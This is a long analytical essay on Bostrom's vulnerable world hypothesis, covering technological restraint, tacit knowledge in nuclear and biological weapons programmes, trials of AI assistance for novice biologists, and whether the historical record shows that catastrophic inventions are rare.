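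The group included researchers who had hoped to create mirror cells. They estimated that this was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody attempt it without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They also asked funders not to support the work. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss which earlier steps should also be off limits. This is hard to decide because individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs, which the body would break down more slowly than ordinary ones. In 2026 there was still no treaty devoted to restraining the work, and restraint depended on scientists, funders and general biosecurity rules.

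Conditions for refusing to make mirror bacteria are unusually favourable. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, people have found it easier to give up a technology when it would take a long time to develop, its benefits were uncertain and the intermediate steps were unprofitable. Mirror bacteria meet the first two conditions but only partly meet the third, because companies may want the tools for making mirror molecules, and people will learn much of what they would need from research on building ordinary cells from scratch. Bostrom has this kind of indirect route in mind. If scientists still refuse to make mirror bacteria when a single laboratory could do it in a year, their refusal will be much stronger evidence against his conjecture than it is today.

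### How restraint maintains itself

Bostrom expects general progress to make every neglected technology easy, but this leaves out an opposite effect. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of its three investigated cases, describes how limits on using a technology also slow its development. Nuclear power plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction in many countries, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. High costs then gave people another reason not to build. In the United States, safety rules increased construction costs tenfold.

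Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, faces a similar circular problem. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year and cost a thousandth as much. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they have also stopped small experiments that might provide the evidence. A norm against such research can still weaken quickly. For decades, few climate scientists would write about the subject. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers increased more than twentyfold in two years.

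The third case is vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but researchers did not test a Covid vaccine this way until regulators had already approved several based on ordinary trials. AI Impacts attributes this caution partly to how people judge regulators and ethics boards. People blame them for approving something harmful, but give them little credit when an approval goes well and rarely hold them responsible for benefits they prevented.

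These examples show that restraint can be very strong, but they don't show that it is wise. The summary calls the current nuclear safety regime a grave mistake, and thousands of people may have died because a vaccine did not come earlier. It is also unclear how tempting these technologies were. A faster vaccine would have been very valuable to the world, but Pfizer or Moderna might have earned little extra from it, and much of the benefit of nuclear power goes to people who breathe cleaner air and pay nothing for it. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt its cases. If no company or state expected to gain much, competition put little pressure on them to proceed.

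Restraint that is mostly effective may not be enough for black balls. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one, so a policy that prevents most of them removes most of the danger. According to the summary, powerful AI might be different, since a single system could endanger the whole world. The same is true of a mirror bacterium or a sufficiently lethal virus. A ban as effective as the one on germline editing, which had one known violator in its first few years, would fail against a technology that needs to appear only once to cause catastrophe.

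### Bans and steering

Bostrom proposes differential technological development as a way to make use of delay, since refusal may fail. Suppose that a new weapon brings a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until a defence is ready. The total risk is about 18 per cent if the defence comes ten years after the weapon, and about 10 per cent if it comes after five. Delaying the weapon shortens this gap only if work on the defence continues in the meantime, whereas a halt to all biological research would delay the vaccine along with the pathogen.

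This is why Bostrom thinks order and timing matter even if people eventually build everything, and why he rejects the excuse that somebody else will do the work anyway. He adds that even if devastation were unavoidable, many people would want it to happen later, when they and their families might no longer be alive. In *Superintelligence*, he points out that researchers use the excuse selectively. They protest that a funding cut would be futile because foreign colleagues would do the work anyway, but they rarely turn down an increase for the same reason.

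In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe calls differential technological development very important but gives several reasons to doubt that it is feasible. His example is the seatbelt, a protective technology that engineers could have invented before the dangerous one. Somebody would have to find two technically possible paths at a point where a little extra effort would decide between them. Such opportunities are hard to find because businesses compete fiercely to know what is possible next. That person would then have to predict where each path leads, including all the later inventions it makes possible. And if a protective technology is profitable, the market might have produced it a year or two later anyway.

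These doubts support Cremer and Kemp's suggestion that an outright ban may be simpler than adjusting the speed of many connected technologies. A ban requires a judgment about one danger and gives people a clear rule to invoke against violators. But bans are less simple in practice. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and because it permits work with dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge what a laboratory intended. A ban on mirror bacteria has to draw a line somewhere between useful drugs and living cells. The Montreal Protocol would probably have failed if chemists had not developed substitutes for the chemicals it restricted, so it also depended on steering technology.

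The two policies also partly overlap. Bostrom cites strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of differential technological development, so he sees a ban as one way to slow a dangerous technology. He differs from Cremer and Kemp mainly in expecting less from such measures. He thinks bans protect against particular dangers, and perhaps only for a time, whereas Cremer and Kemp call it "empirically dubious" to think that people cannot halt or delay dangerous technologies.

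Cremer and Kemp also argue that people who assume a technology is inevitable stop looking for alternatives. They remark that if the world had to develop every dangerous technology, it would already be in the kind of permanent "lock-in" that existential risk researchers fear. They see no reason, for example, why people could not build defences against asteroids without also pursuing many dangerous inventions. The history of restraint gives this argument some support, since many people at the time expected states to build several of the weapons on Maas's list. But Dafoe warns that reformers with a naive idea of what is possible may spend their effort where competition will cancel it out. Both warnings are reasonable, and reformers can heed them by asking who would gain from each technology and whether anyone could see them cheating.

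### How long restraint lasts

The record supports the claim that people can delay a technology, but not the claim that they can refuse one permanently. The modern restraints are too young to support the stronger claim. If a ban had a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in each decade, it would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting fifty years but only a 12 per cent chance of lasting two hundred. Half a century of success is therefore weak evidence that a ban will be permanent. Tokugawa Japan's isolation did last two hundred years, but a foreign fleet then ended it within months.

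This evidence refutes the view that people cannot steer technology at all. It also counts against the idea that competition makes every useful weapon irresistible, although the clearest successes are those where competition was weak. It does not prove Bostrom's completion conjecture, which is about what people will do if research never stops, and no record of a few decades could prove or refute such a claim.

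As with draws from the urn, a delay can become a permanent refusal only if the risk of failure keeps falling fast enough. Enforcement would have to keep improving while the technology became cheaper and more people became able to build it.

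## Whether ease of destruction belongs to the technology or to society

The easier a dangerous technology is to build, the more people could build it. Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability includes the words "so easy to use", and as an extreme case he imagines that "any halfwit" could make a thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. The definition makes ease sound like a property of the technology, but how easy a task is depends on a person's training, their tools and the people they can ask for help, and societies provide most of these.

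Some limits on building a weapon are natural, such as the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. Others are social, because they depend on who has the skill, controls the supplies and can organize the work. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, lists what a state needs for a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A society can have more or less of nearly everything on this list after the uranium or plutonium.

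If a dangerous technology is difficult to make mostly for social reasons, a society might be able to keep it difficult. The society might even lose the ability to make it, although Bostrom says people "cannot un-invent" technologies.

### Skill in bomb design

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and from one another, and cannot fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. In 1995 MacKenzie and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi published a study of how much tacit knowledge goes into nuclear weapons. They used histories of the first bomb and of later national programmes, and interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories about unclassified matters.

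By 1943 physicists understood the principle of the atomic bomb so well that some expected the design to be simple. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought a bomb would be easy to put together once somebody had made the plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the unexpected work was practical engineering, which required more kinds of skill than any small group could have.

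By the late 1980s American nuclear weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still relied on judgment. The programs only approximated a real explosion, so a designer had to know when to trust them. A recruit took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, working beside senior colleagues. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't. By one estimate, the country had about fifty good designers.

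These witnesses had a reason to stress judgment, because governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests and designers who opposed it could argue that their skill would decay without testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but they point out that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

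### Losing the ability to make a weapon

People can lose a skill that nobody has written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for about two generations, the last experienced designers would die without training successors. Textbooks and drawings would survive, but a state that wanted the bomb would have to repeat something like the original process of invention. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, calls the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong".

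MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the bomb could be reinvented if the skills to build it were lost. Later builders would know that it was possible, which the scientists of 1942 did not. They could learn some of the skills from the nuclear power industry or from work on conventional explosives, and a group that took shortcuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows movement without preventing it. If relearning took years, inspectors and intelligence agencies would have more time to notice the attempt.

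A later episode fits this account well. In the 2000s American officials wanted to refurbish an ageing warhead and found that they could no longer make one of its materials, codenamed Fogbank. They had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The United States, a rich state with a working laboratory, was able to relearn the process, but only after years of delay and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

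Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the argument from forgetting to "unmaking". He treats a nuclear arsenal as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and thinks disarmament would be most durable if states took the whole system apart. This would include losing tacit knowledge, developing new forms of governance and changing how people think about the weapons.

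The claim that we "cannot un-invent" a technology is therefore too strong, but correcting it does little to weaken Bostrom's hypothesis. People would forget how to make a weapon only after everyone had stopped making it, and that would take the kind of agreement he thinks states cannot reliably reach. Forgetting also protects least against the weapons he fears most. People could forget how to build a modern warhead because it takes so much skill, but a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery would take almost none, so there would be little to forget.

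### States that learned for themselves

The history of other nuclear programmes, which MacKenzie and Spinardi also set out, gives their argument mixed support.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Help from earlier bomb designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy, but no personal contact |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
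| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known personal contact |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Some papers left by Soviet advisers, but no hands-on teaching |

All the later programmes took longer than the American one, including the two that set out to copy an American bomb. The Soviet designers had a description and diagram from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people. Officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that written information did not spare the copiers most of the work.

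But the same dates suggest that personal teaching made little difference. Britain had Los Alamos veterans and France had no known contact with bomb designers, yet both took about five years. The comparison is rough, because other British organizations were slow to release skilled staff to the bomb project, and every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. They also note that the first test in each of these countries seems to have succeeded.

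Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the "Nth Country Experiment" of the 1960s, in which an American weapons laboratory tested whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. The laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. In under three years they produced a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. But they never had to build it, and when they wanted to test something, weapons experts worked out what the test would have shown.

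Libya, by contrast, bought equipment and bomb documents from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, but much of the equipment was still in crates when Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003.

A lack of skill usually only delays a capable state, because a government with good engineers, plenty of money and ten years can develop the skill itself. Type 1 is about individuals and small groups, who can't hire thousands of specialists, so a lack of skill protects the world from them far better.

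### Why biological weapons programmes struggled

Nuclear history cannot show how much protection the need for skill gives on its own, because a bomb also needs a scarce material. Biology is a better test, since living things reproduce and many are common in nature.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She argues that bioweapons programmes depended less on equipment and recipes than on stable teams, in which people with different skills worked together for years and learned from one another's mistakes. Secrecy damaged such teams. Soviet officials divided the work so strictly that scientists often didn't know what their colleagues were doing. When officials opened a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, they sent it written procedures and experienced staff from older sites,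 but the plant still took years to reach its goals. Ouagrham-Gormley also blames bad management for much of Iraq's slow progress.

In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security, criticizes how analysts infer danger from published results. In 2002 a laboratory in New York State announced that it had made poliovirus using the virus's published genetic sequence. Many commentators took this to mean that terrorists would soon be able to do the same. Vogel found that the scientists had relied on craft skills that their laboratory had built up over many years and that readers could not learn from the paper.

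The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, is the best-known case outside government. It had a great deal of money, access to the published literature, and thousands of followers, some of them trained scientists. Its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody. It had more success with chemical weapons, killing more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

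For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the group. They found that its strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons projects but hard to assess their progress honestly. The leader gave important jobs to people he trusted, who were not always the most competent, and fear of the police interrupted the work. Despite the group's failures, they considered such groups dangerous and compared the risk to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

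Laws and treaties helped force both the Soviet programme and Aum to work in secret, and the secrecy hurt them. People who want a forbidden weapon can't advertise for staff, consult outside experts or present their results at a conference. Ordinary law enforcement therefore makes such weapons harder to build even when it catches nobody. This supports Bostrom's critics, because the police who worried Aum fell far short of the near-perfect system that he thinks a vulnerable world would need. It is less clear how far the point extends, since there have been few such programmes and all of them used the tools of their time.

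### Turning skill into a product

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept this history and reply that it covers only past tools. Early photographers had to prepare their own plates and handle the chemicals. In 1888 Kodak began to sell a camera that customers sent back to the factory when the film was full. Customers only had to press a button, because the factory staff now did the skilled work. Bostrom likewise thinks that a black ball that only specialists can use at first might some years later reach the point where "an average individual could master it". His hypothesis is about that later point, so the failures of the 1990s do not refute it.

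MacKenzie and Spinardi call this process "black boxing" and agree that it makes weapons easier to build. At Los Alamos, a group of women spent weeks on calculations that a cheap computer can now do. But MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt that products can replace skilled people altogether. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought specialized equipment from companies in at least seven countries and collected the published research. It had several bomb designs on paper but had not settled on a practical one. A shortage of skilled staff was one of its main weaknesses. New machines had removed the need for some skills, but Iraq still needed people who could choose the machines, run them and combine the results.

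The reply has become more forceful in biology. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so societies should not rely on inexperience for protection. If that is right, the difficulty of learning advanced work offers little protection, because a destructive person would choose something simpler. Aum's record suggests that a badly run group can fail even at simpler work, but a future group may be better run.

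Machines can also do some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the instruments. Somebody who uses such a laboratory needs less practical skill because, as with Kodak's camera, the supplier has the skill instead. People still built AutoDNA, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals.

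It matters whether companies sell machines or services. The owner of a machine can use it in private, but a service has staff who can ask what an order is for and refuse it. Bostrom proposes selling DNA synthesis as a service, which would have this advantage, and also suggests stricter rules on whom biotechnology suppliers may sell to. A machine and a service would both build in the same skill, but the service would give society more control over who benefits from it. The choice between them depends far more on law and business than on physics.

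### Trials of AI help for novices

If AI models can do the work of an experienced colleague, they could make biology easier without new laboratory equipment. Researchers have begun to test this by giving some novices a model and others only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, without an instructor or written procedures. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

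Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people finished, the results are consistent with AI having more than doubled the chance of success or having cut it by three-quarters. The AI group did show signs of a modest benefit along the way. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. In one basic task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, though chance could explain that gap. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

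*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a common procedure with bacteria. Three of the five with an AI model completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion, and staff also helped participants who got stuck. During preparations for the pilot, an earlier model kept producing instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, a mistake anybody in the room would have noticed.

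AI helped much more with tasks that people could do at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four sets of problems that experts had also attempted, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them.

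These results seem to show that AI can supply book knowledge but not manual skill, but a newer analysis suggests that some novices may have failed because the models gave them bad instructions. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on work by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, which examined what the models had told participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues and found that the advice was often wrong. A better model can correct that without teaching anybody manual skill, and according to the analysis, models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

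The trial by Hong and colleagues is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about later ones. It also left out some social limits, because the organizers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials. An attacker would have to obtain these without attracting attention, but might have more time than the trial's eight weeks.

### What nature fixes and what society can change

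The reply about future tools works only if a weapon's physical requirements are low. Better tools can remove the need for skill, but not the need for enough plutonium or uranium. Physics determines how much of this material a bomb needs, but the difficulty of producing it depends on technology. As many as 45,000 people worked on building the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Later methods of enriching uranium need far smaller plants and less electricity than earlier ones, and laser enrichment could make the plants smaller still.

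Pathogens require no scarce natural material that governments could guard. Romero-Severson and colleagues call skill one of the main barriers that keep novices from making biological weapons. The critics' point that difficulty is social is therefore most accurate in biology, but for the same reason the difficulty could disappear fastest there. Many people are working to lower these barriers because easier laboratory work benefits doctors, companies and students.

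The steps in building a weapon need not all become easier together. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. The chance of completing the project is then about 3 per cent. Tools that raise the chance at every step to 80 per cent raise the overall chance to about 33 per cent. But if four steps are certain to succeed and the fifth has a 1 per cent chance, perhaps because suppliers check their customers, the overall chance is only 1 per cent. A society can therefore keep a weapon difficult to build by guarding a single step, provided that no other route avoids it.

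Bostrom grants that restricting materials and instruments works well against some threats. He thinks it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere or too much of the economy needs them, as with the glass and batteries in his hypothetical "easy nukes" scenario. The number of attempts also matters, since even a 1 per cent chance of success is too high if hundreds of groups try. Controlling one step is enough only if few people make the attempt, or if the controls tighten as the other steps become easier.

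## The lack of a historical precedent

People have mastered fire and invented poison, gunpowder, dynamite and machine guns, but no easy-to-make technology has ever ended the civilization that invented it. A critic can infer that black balls, the technologies that would do this, are either very rare or imaginary. This record can't refute the vulnerable world hypothesis, which doesn't predict when the disaster would happen. But thousands of years of survivable inventions should be some evidence against it, and how much depends on whether past inventions are representative of future ones.

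### Who argues from the record

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018), in *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of his book *Enlightenment Now*. He takes up a question the historian Thomas Macaulay asked in 1830, which is why people who see only improvement behind them should expect only deterioration ahead. Pinker says that experts predicted nuclear terrorism for forty years and it never happened. In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, he adds that the world survived Stalin and Mao, whom he calls half-mad despots with nuclear weapons. He also borrows the physicist David Deutsch's idea that earlier civilizations fell because they had too little technology, and that better medicine, farming or weapons could have saved them from the plagues, famines and invasions that destroyed them.

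Pinker's favourite example of a false alarm is the Y2K bug. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts feared chaos when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. Torres, who studies existential risk, objects in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* that a prevented disaster looks like a false alarm afterwards. The US Senate's final report concluded that the repairs had averted a crisis, although they may have cost 30 per cent too much. Pinker reasonably answers that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. But they may have relied less on old software, or used programs that others had already repaired.

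False alarms are evidence that people who predict disaster are often wrong. They are weaker evidence about technologies that make mass destruction easy, because none of the predicted disasters involved one. Nuclear terrorism, for example, requires material that is very hard to get, so Bostrom could also have expected it not to happen.

Pinker also relied on the historical record in a bet with the astronomer Martin Rees, which the two describe in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Rees first warned publicly about the dangers of biotechnology in 2002, and he later bet that an act of bioterrorism or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400. He argued that the odds are against any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened. Rees replied that a single sudden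 loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, and that rare extreme events make up most of the risk. After Covid-19 emerged, the two agreed to postpone a decision because they could not rule out a laboratory leak, and in June 2021 they thought the bet might never be settled.

Neither outcome would have given Bostrom a precedent. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, or roughly 0.2 per cent of humanity.

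Other sceptics address related questions. The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that governments and experts exaggerate the danger of nuclear weapons. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in the blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that the evidence behind high estimates of existential risk is often weaker than it first appears, but he is concerned mainly with extinction and similar catastrophes. Hanson complains in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* about missing trend data, not about a missing precedent. Pinker's chapter and essay don't mention Bostrom's hypothesis. The objection that the hypothesis lacks a precedent is therefore partly reconstructed from writers who were mostly arguing about something else.

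### The nearest cases

Bostrom accepts that there is no historical precedent and explains this by saying "we have just been lucky". However, he mentions several cases that resemble a black ball.

Bostrom cites Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), which argues that the Easter Islanders cut down their palm forest and then suffered famine, war and a steep fall in population before Europeans arrived in 1722. If Diamond is right, this is a better precedent than critics usually allow, because the islanders were isolated and outsiders could not have caused the collapse. But the archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo attribute much of the deforestation to rats, which arrived with the first settlers and ate the palm nuts. They also doubt that the population was ever large enough to collapse as Diamond describes. In 2024, Moreno-Mayar and colleagues reported that the genomes of 15 islanders who had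 lived between about 1670 and 1950 showed no sign of a collapse in the 1600s. The documented disaster came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders carried off much of the population and smallpox killed many of those who remained. By 1877 only about 110 people were left.

Even in Diamond's version, nobody discovered anything new. People had felled trees for thousands of years, and the harm built up slowly from many small acts, as in Type 2b. Bostrom's other local example, the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde in Colorado, is an even weaker precedent. They abandoned their cliff dwellings during a long drought in the late thirteenth century, but many moved south, and their descendants live in the Pueblo communities of New Mexico and Arizona.

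**The Americas after 1492.** Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that about 56 million people had died in the Americas by 1600, roughly 90 per cent of the population and a tenth of humanity. Bostrom suggests that ocean-going ships and European weapons amounted to a black ball for the indigenous peoples. He also thinks that the superior technology of modern humans probably helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. But the Europeans who invented the ships grew rich from them. And although conquest and forced labour killed many people in the Americas, most died of diseases such as smallpox and measles, which were not inventions.

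This case may be more relevant now than it was in 1492. Several largely separate civilizations existed then, and one could ruin another without harming itself. Bostrom's threshold applies to humanity as a single civilization, so a comparable disaster today would be self-inflicted. The American epidemics were so deadly because nobody there had been exposed to the diseases before. Everyone alive could be in the same position if somebody engineered a sufficiently new pathogen.

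Bostrom also looks for precedents in evolutionary dead ends, treating adaptations in other species as if they were inventions. Some flowering plants evolve the ability to fertilize themselves. This helps a plant that has no partner nearby, but its descendants lose genetic variety and may be unable to adapt when conditions change. Some spiders that live in colonies become inbred in a similar way. In each case, a change that benefits individuals can doom the whole lineage without any intent to harm. But unlike people, plants and spiders can't study what happened to earlier lineages or agree to stop, so these cases are at most a precedent for a society that never looks ahead.

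The nuclear weapons of the Cold War come closest to Bostrom's threshold. According to the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, American military planners estimated in 1961 that their own attack on the Soviet bloc and China would kill about 600 million people, roughly a fifth of the world's population at the time. The attack never happened, and how close it came to happening is still disputed.

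Some alarms were serious. In November 1979, American screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. A sceptic can reply that other officers would have checked the radar before anyone launched a missile, just as the Americans checked theirs in 1979.

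Bostrom reports both high and low estimates of the risk of nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in war at between one in three and one in two. In a 2013 study, Carl Lundgren used a list of near misses to estimate that the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war was below 50 per cent. Mueller and Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, thought the probability of nuclear war had always been very low. Waltz thought the bomb itself made leaders cautious, while Mueller thought leaders who remembered the Second World War would have avoided another world war anyway.

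Counting near misses can't settle this, because the answer depends on how likely each one was to turn into war. Suppose there were twenty. The chance of avoiding war every time was about 54 per cent if each had a 3 per cent chance of causing one, and about 98 per cent if each had a 0.1 per cent chance. Each crisis happened only once, so nobody can measure these chances directly.

One detail in Bostrom's notes may help his critics. A former commander of the American Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the United States knew where each Soviet missile submarine was and could have attacked them at very short notice. Bostrom mentions this to suggest that the submarines may have been less secure than most strategists believed. But it also means that the Americans may have come closer to a safe first strike than people realised, and they did not strike. The precedent is limited, because they would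 still have had to destroy the Soviet Union's bombers and land-based missiles, and because nuclear weapons were hard enough to build that only governments could do it.

### What a clean record implies

Suppose that every invention has the same unknown chance p of being a black ball, and that somebody begins by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Mathematicians call this a uniform prior. Averaged over all these values, the chance of N harmless draws in a row is 1/(N + 1), and the chance of N + M harmless draws is 1/(N + M + 1). After N harmless draws, the chance that the next M will also be harmless is the ratio of these, (N + 1)/(N + M + 1). The chance of at least one black ball among the next M is therefore

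M/(N + M + 1).

When M equals N, this chance is just under one half. After 1,000 harmless inventions, the chance that the next one is a black ball is about 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one black ball is about 9 per cent among the next 100 inventions, 50 per cent among the next 1,000, and 90 per cent among the next 9,000.

On this calculation, Pinker and Bostrom can both be right. Pinker says the odds are against something that has never happened, which is true of the next invention and even of the next hundred. Bostrom is concerned with what happens if people keep inventing indefinitely. How historians count inventions hardly matters, because the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of M to N. The pace of invention matters a great deal, because if the total number of inventions doubles every twenty years, the next twenty years will contain as many draws as all of history so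 far, and the calculation gives even odds of a black ball in that time.

That conclusion should make people suspicious of the uniform prior. Before anybody had invented anything, someone with this prior would have given the first stone axe a 50 per cent chance of ruining its makers, and would have given only a 0.1 per cent chance that p was below 1 in 1,000. Few people would accept either belief, and other priors give very different results.

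| Belief before any invention | Chance of a black ball in the next draw, after 1,000 harmless ones | In the next 1,000 | In the next 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value of p is equally likely | 0.1% | 50% | 90% |
| Small values are likelier, with even odds that p is below about 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 7% | 21% |
| Even odds that p is exactly zero; otherwise every value is equally likely | 0.0001% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

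The middle row uses a prior density proportional to p⁻⁰·⁹. In the last row, the odds that the urn is safe start even and rise to about 1,000 to 1 after a thousand harmless draws. The figure of one half therefore comes mostly from the prior rather than from history, and people who disagree about the hypothesis will usually disagree about the prior too.

All three rows also assume that p stays the same and that future inventions resemble past ones. These assumptions can fail badly. In early 1945, the most powerful bomb in use was equivalent to roughly six or seven tons of TNT. In August, a bomb equivalent to about 15,000 tons destroyed Hiroshima. Nobody could have predicted such a jump by studying earlier explosives. If new organisms or new kinds of weapon differ as much from earlier inventions, the long harmless history of ploughs, looms and radios is weak evidence about them. A cautious person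 would count only inventions of the relevant kind. If there have been 20 of those, the uniform prior gives a 49 per cent chance of a black ball among the next 20. But there is no agreed way to decide which inventions to count, and a pessimist can always raise the estimate by choosing a narrower group.

Critics can also cite the atomic bomb, which brought one of the largest jumps in destructive power in history but did not devastate the civilization that built it.

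Precautions can also change p. If people get better at avoiding or containing dangerous inventions, the formula overstates the risk, and if the risk falls fast enough, they may never draw a black ball. How critics should read the historical record also depends on what prevented past disasters. If it was treaties and policing, then ordinary institutions have worked so far, which supports Bostrom's critics. If people stayed safe only because dangerous weapons were hard to make, better tools could remove that protection.

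Bostrom's word "lucky" can mean that an outcome was improbable or that nobody earned it. A man who crosses a field unharmed without checking for mines is lucky in the second sense, even if mines are very rare in that country. Bostrom contrasts luck with care and wisdom, so he probably means that people did little to earn their safety. The long record of harmless inventions is good evidence that the average risk of past inventions was low, which counts against the claim that survival was improbable. If each invention had carried a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 1,000 harmless inventions in a row would have been about 0.004 per cent. With a risk of 1 in 10,000, it would have been about 90 per cent.

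### What survivors can observe

One objection to this reasoning is that people can't find their own extinction in the historical record. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this problem can lead scientists to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, because only a planet with a fairly quiet recent past will have scientists on it.

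If 50 of 100 Earth-like planets suffered a great catastrophe, and intelligent life survived on only 5 of those 50, there would be 55 planets with anyone left to study the past. Only 5 of them would have a catastrophe in their history, so their inhabitants would put the frequency at about 9 per cent when it is really 50 per cent. If no intelligent life ever survived a catastrophe, no remaining population would find one in its past, however dangerous the universe was. Torres uses this effect against Pinker and quotes Ćirković, who calls it a fallacy to dismiss existential disasters because none has happened in the last million years.

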